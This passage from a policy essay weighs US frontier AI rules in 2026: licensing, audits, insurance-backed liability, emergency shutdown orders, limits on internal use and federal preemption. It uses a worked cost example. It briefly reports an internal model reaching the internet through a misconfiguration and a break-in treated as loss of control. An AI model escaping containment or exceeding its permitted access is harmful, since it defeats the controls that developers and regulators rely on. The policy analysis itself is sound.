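The two examples differ mainly in whether the careful developer has a substantial lead. That lead is often small and hard to measure. Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 in exploiting software flaws was uncertain, and OpenAI had a model it rated Critical for hacking five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A careful developer that stays at the frontier may also help careless ones directly if they can distil its models. The developers' argument for staying is stronger where a rival can advance without copying them and would not slow down if they left.

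Every developer can also consider itself the careful one. The same problem arises between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build human-level AI before anyone else. A main assumption of this view is that another country is racing or soon will be, and the first country can make this true by racing. The paper argues that racing has severe problems even if a country considers only its own interests.

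A developer can be more careful than its least careful rival without leaving the industry. It can keep selling its existing models, continue safety research and delay only the next large training run. Whether it then falls behind the frontier depends on how long the delay lasts and how far ahead it was. OpenAI's two-week pause did not stop it from releasing Astra in early September, but a year's delay could set a developer back much further, and no leading laboratory has yet tried one.

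## Which rules would change what developers choose?

A developer that promises to withhold dangerous models can drop the promise later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its general promise to pause. A law can hold a developer to a limit by forbidding risky releases or making them unprofitable. American legislators and commentators are mainly discussing licences, audited safety standards, liability backed by insurance, emergency shutdowns and limits on internal use.

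Invented numbers make these rules easier to compare. Suppose a developer has finished a model that will earn $10 million a day, and its testers find a weakness that would take 30 days to fix. Fixing it before release would cost $300 million in sales. Releasing the model at once carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and the fix would lower that chance to 0.2%. The fix would prevent $900 million of expected harm, so waiting is better overall unless the delay costs users more than $600 million on top of the lost sales.

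But the company could pay no more than $5 billion in damages, so waiting saves it only $90 million in expected payouts. It would be $210 million better off releasing the model immediately. A rule has to outweigh that $210 million to change the company's decision.

### Licensing before release

The company cannot earn the extra $210 million if it needs a licence that the regulator will not grant until the weakness is fixed. The federal bill closest to such a rule is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Compulsory testing works like a licence only if the government can also block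 the sale of a model that does badly.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Licensing has also had some unexpected supporters. OpenAI openly called for it in 2023, according to CSIS. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed in June was voluntary.

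The history of drug regulation gives evidence for both sides. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The United States largely escaped the birth defects that the drug caused in more than 10,000 children elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, although the decline began before the law. Patients who miss out on a delayed drug seldom know it, so officials hear much more about the drugs they wrongly approve.

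An AI regulator could be too cautious for the same reason. If its review took 90 days instead of 30, the company in the example would lose another $600 million in sales, and users would wait two more months for the model. A deadline would limit the delay. The law could let the company release the model unless the regulator objected by then, as with the first human trial of a drug.

Senate negotiators have considered something similar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of September, the negotiators had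 not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

An understaffed regulator would delay safe models if every model needed a licence, but if it could only block models, it might let a dangerous one through because nobody had examined it in time. It is better to risk the delay for a model that might help someone build a pathogen, but probably not for an ordinary update to a coding assistant, so requiring a licence makes most sense for a short list of dangerous capabilities.

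Companies could also challenge a licence on free-speech grounds. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A licence that depended on whether a model could break into a hospital's network would be easier to defend than one that, like China's, depended largely on the model's political opinions.

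### Standards and audits

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with a company's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development in three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of its compliance with it. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which none of the three state laws does.

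A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, who could read unredacted records at any time. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would have to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The incident rules would also fill a gap in the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical incident require no harm, and that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. One of the three is loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

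The fines are a weaker deterrent, with a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. If releasing the model without the fix broke one rule for 30 days, the company in the example would pay $30 million and still come out $180 million ahead. A fine of $10 million a day would remove the whole gain.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the July bill lets companies decide whether a high-risk model's benefits justify releasing it. The verifier provides a second opinion, but according to the summary, the verifier must refer a model to the commerce secretary only if catastrophe is imminent. The summary describes no way for an unfavorable assessment to stop a release in other cases.

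Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage-backed securities received top ratings. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new regulation, prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards and has long studied how they fail.

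An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to keep auditors honest. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and that the factories cut their pollution. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still hire their own verifiers, though Congress's audit office would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. Random assignment would be harder with only a few qualified firms, but the government could at least choose the verifier and collect the fee.

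Using private verifiers partly answers the objection that regulators lack expertise. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, whereas private firms can pay more. The agency still needs some experts of its own to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

Critics of regulation often add that audits favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 10% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but less than 0.01% at Anthropic. In a release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin replied that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. His reply is fair with respect to audits, because a company would need one only after spending $1 billion on AI. The thresholds may in fact exempt too many companies. As under the state laws, a company with plenty of investors' money but no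 sales would escape the main duties. According to the summary, the under secretary could raise the thresholds, but it mentions no power to lower them.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

Suppose instead that the law makes the company fully liable and requires it to carry $20 billion of insurance. An insurer that charged only its expected payout would ask $400 million to cover the model now and $40 million once the company had fixed it. Waiting would save $360 million in premiums and cost $300 million in sales, so the company would wait, and no official would have to decide when the model was ready.

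Insurers can also demand precautions. Nineteenth-century American boiler insurers employed engineers to inspect the boilers they covered. A 1957 law requires the owners of American nuclear reactors to buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site, and to contribute jointly if an accident at any site costs more, up to about $16 billion in total. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up their own inspectorate. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to object to a rival's careless release, which it now mainly has a reason to copy.

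For this to work, insurers need to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Lorica doubts that they can price risks that are hard to measure and have little history, or easily separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the business that deployed it. If the insurer in the example could not tell whether the company had fixed the weakness, it would charge the same premium either way and pay the damages that the company would otherwise have paid itself. The gain from releasing at once would then rise from $210 million to $300 million, so the insurance would make the problem worse. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that wider car insurance led to more traffic deaths in the United States, which suggests the same effect. Independent tests would give insurers better information, so compulsory insurance would probably work only alongside audits.

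Congress has paid more attention to liability than to insurance. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a framework on catastrophic risks. Easier lawsuits would do more to help the families suing OpenAI than to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer still cannot lose more than it owns.

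### Emergency shutdown

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to stretch export control law to take two Anthropic models offline. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary an explicit power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to state in each order what would end it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

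The threat of a suspension order does less to prevent a risky release than one might expect. A 45-day suspension would cost the company in the example $450 million. If fixing the weakness before release would avoid the order, the company should delay only if it thinks the chance of an order is above about 47%. Orders would be that predictable only if officials were very good at spotting dangerous models. The power is more useful for limiting the damage from a model already on sale, because the penalties are large enough to make companies obey an order. Breaking one could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

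Companies may also cooperate to avoid an order. In 2011, Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls, but the agency did not issue its first order until 2018 because companies nearly always recalled their products when asked. OpenAI similarly agreed to a request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, though it had no published standard to compare the request with.

Political misuse is a serious danger. President Trump's administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it shut down the company's models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump personally lobbied the board of the chip company Nvidia in November to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A president who tries to influence who runs a company might also try to influence which companies' models stay online.

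But officials were able to act against Anthropic in June without any of the bill's protections, so leaving the power out of the law does not prevent its misuse. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. One weakness is that the secretary could issue the provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and the order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. Another is that an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence that Howard Lutnick cited in June. Congress could shorten the first order and require government testers to examine the model before anyone extended the order.

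### Limits on internal use

A rule that applies only at release gives a developer more reason to keep its strongest models for itself. During the 30-day wait in the example, the company could use the unfixed model to write code and train its successor. The company would then lose less from the delay, but the model would still have the weakness while working inside the company, where it may have the most access.

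Lorica describes how, in September, a mistake in a network's settings let an internal OpenAI model reach parts of the internet. The company put some of its training on hold and improved its protections. Lorica considers security during training the least controversial subject for regulation. OpenAI's own precautions, such as cutting off live internet access and adding several layers of isolation, could become legal requirements without anyone having to define superintelligence.

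American law already regulates some dangerous materials before anyone sells them. For example, a laboratory must register with the government to keep anthrax, even if it only does research. Registration lets officials know which laboratories have anthrax, though it does not prevent every accident. In 2014 dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to run the system, may have been exposed to live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill its samples properly.

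The FRONTIER Act would move slightly in this direction by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and allowing emergency orders to suspend that use. Other proposals would make a developer evaluate each model before using it to build the next one. Lorica finds this practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria, since a company's own assessment might not be enough. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others say that California will have to deal with the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could suddenly make progress much faster.

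A third idea is to require three to nine months of public use before a developer may use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools. The rule would also encourage developers to release even dangerous models sooner, to start the waiting period. Programmers already use agents to improve training software, so Lorica cannot see what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit without a clear definition.

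Competition from China is a stronger objection to limits on internal use than to rules on sales, because limits on internal use slow research itself. In late 2025, closed models led their mostly Chinese open-weight rivals by an average of three months. A 30-day delay would use up about a third of that lead, though a company could do much of an evaluation while it prepared the model for release.

The US government has other ways to protect the lead. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Refusing such sales might do more to preserve the lead than sparing American companies a month of safety work, but it would not stop anyone from downloading the models Chinese companies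 have already published.

An international agreement could reduce the disadvantage of acting alone. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. The company in the example would still be $210 million better off releasing its model until some country turned those principles into a rule with a penalty.

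### Should federal law override state law?

Washington's fight over AI law has been as much about who makes the rules as about what they require. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the first Republicans to object were worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. That December a coalition of tech companies, supported by the White House's AI adviser, tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

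President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works mainly by threatening lawsuits and lost funding.

The pressure worked in Utah, where a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator. The pressure failed in Illinois, which passed its audit law in July 2026, and in Connecticut, whose governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

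In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte and Trahan responded in June with a draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the draft should not pass, but that a version with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

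The sponsors narrowed the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws but removed its time limit. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development | 3 years |
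| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text unpublished |

For example, if New York shortened its incident-reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24, the July bill would override the change. The November version would leave it in force, and developers would then probably follow New York's deadline everywhere, because one reporting system is simpler to run than several.

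Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that a federal override of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, and most of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 had nothing to do with frontier models. The three frontier laws share most of their wording, so complying with all three costs a large developer little more than complying with one.

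Overriding state laws would also limit states' ability to experiment with AI rules, a loss that is harder to measure. California, New York and Illinois tried different rules before Congress agreed on any, and CSIS argues that federal legislators should learn from their experience rather than treat it as an obstacle. ARI warned that the July bill would permanently restrict what states can do. If the federal rules turned out to be too weak, only Congress could correct them, and Congress has been slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached the floor.

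### What developers support

Developers have mostly supported rules that resemble what they already do. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law for the largest developers and endorsed California's SB 53, which required companies to publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic already had. Such a law changes little for Anthropic but requires more disclosure from any rival that has been less open. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal didn't require developers to protect model weights from theft, since all the other frameworks it compared did.

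Stricter rules have met more resistance. OpenAI called for licences in 2023 but opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, even though the bill required no licence. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. New York's original RAISE bill required outside evaluation of models, but CSIS reports that legislators removed this requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS adds that a company may prefer light rules because it wants flexibility, not because it wants to do less for safety. That is plausible, but companies with either motive would ask for light rules.

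Developers and their backers have also spent on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI laws. Its main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported plans to spend many millions on advertisements against him. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donations are personal, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than a gift from the company would be.

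These sums are small compared with what a rule could cost. A company that expected a law to cost it $300 million could profitably spend up to $30 million to make the law 10 percentage points less likely to pass. Anthropic's gift is harder to explain by profit alone, because stricter laws would apply to Anthropic too. Dario Amodei has also said the government should be able to block dangerous models, a power that could cost Anthropic far more than a transparency law. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and strict rules might hurt its rivals more. It would also be better off under a law with hearings and deadlines than if it received another letter like Lutnick's.

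The November revision of the FRONTIER Act gives companies less reason to support the bill. Under the July version, they would have accepted federal audits and emergency orders in return for relief from state duties. They would now take on the federal duties and still have to meet the stricter state ones. The sponsors did gain the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which backed the July version after they responded to its criticisms of the draft, according to Capitol Releases.

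LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto any bill that passed. A stronger override of state law is one of the few things Democrats could offer Republicans in exchange for their votes.
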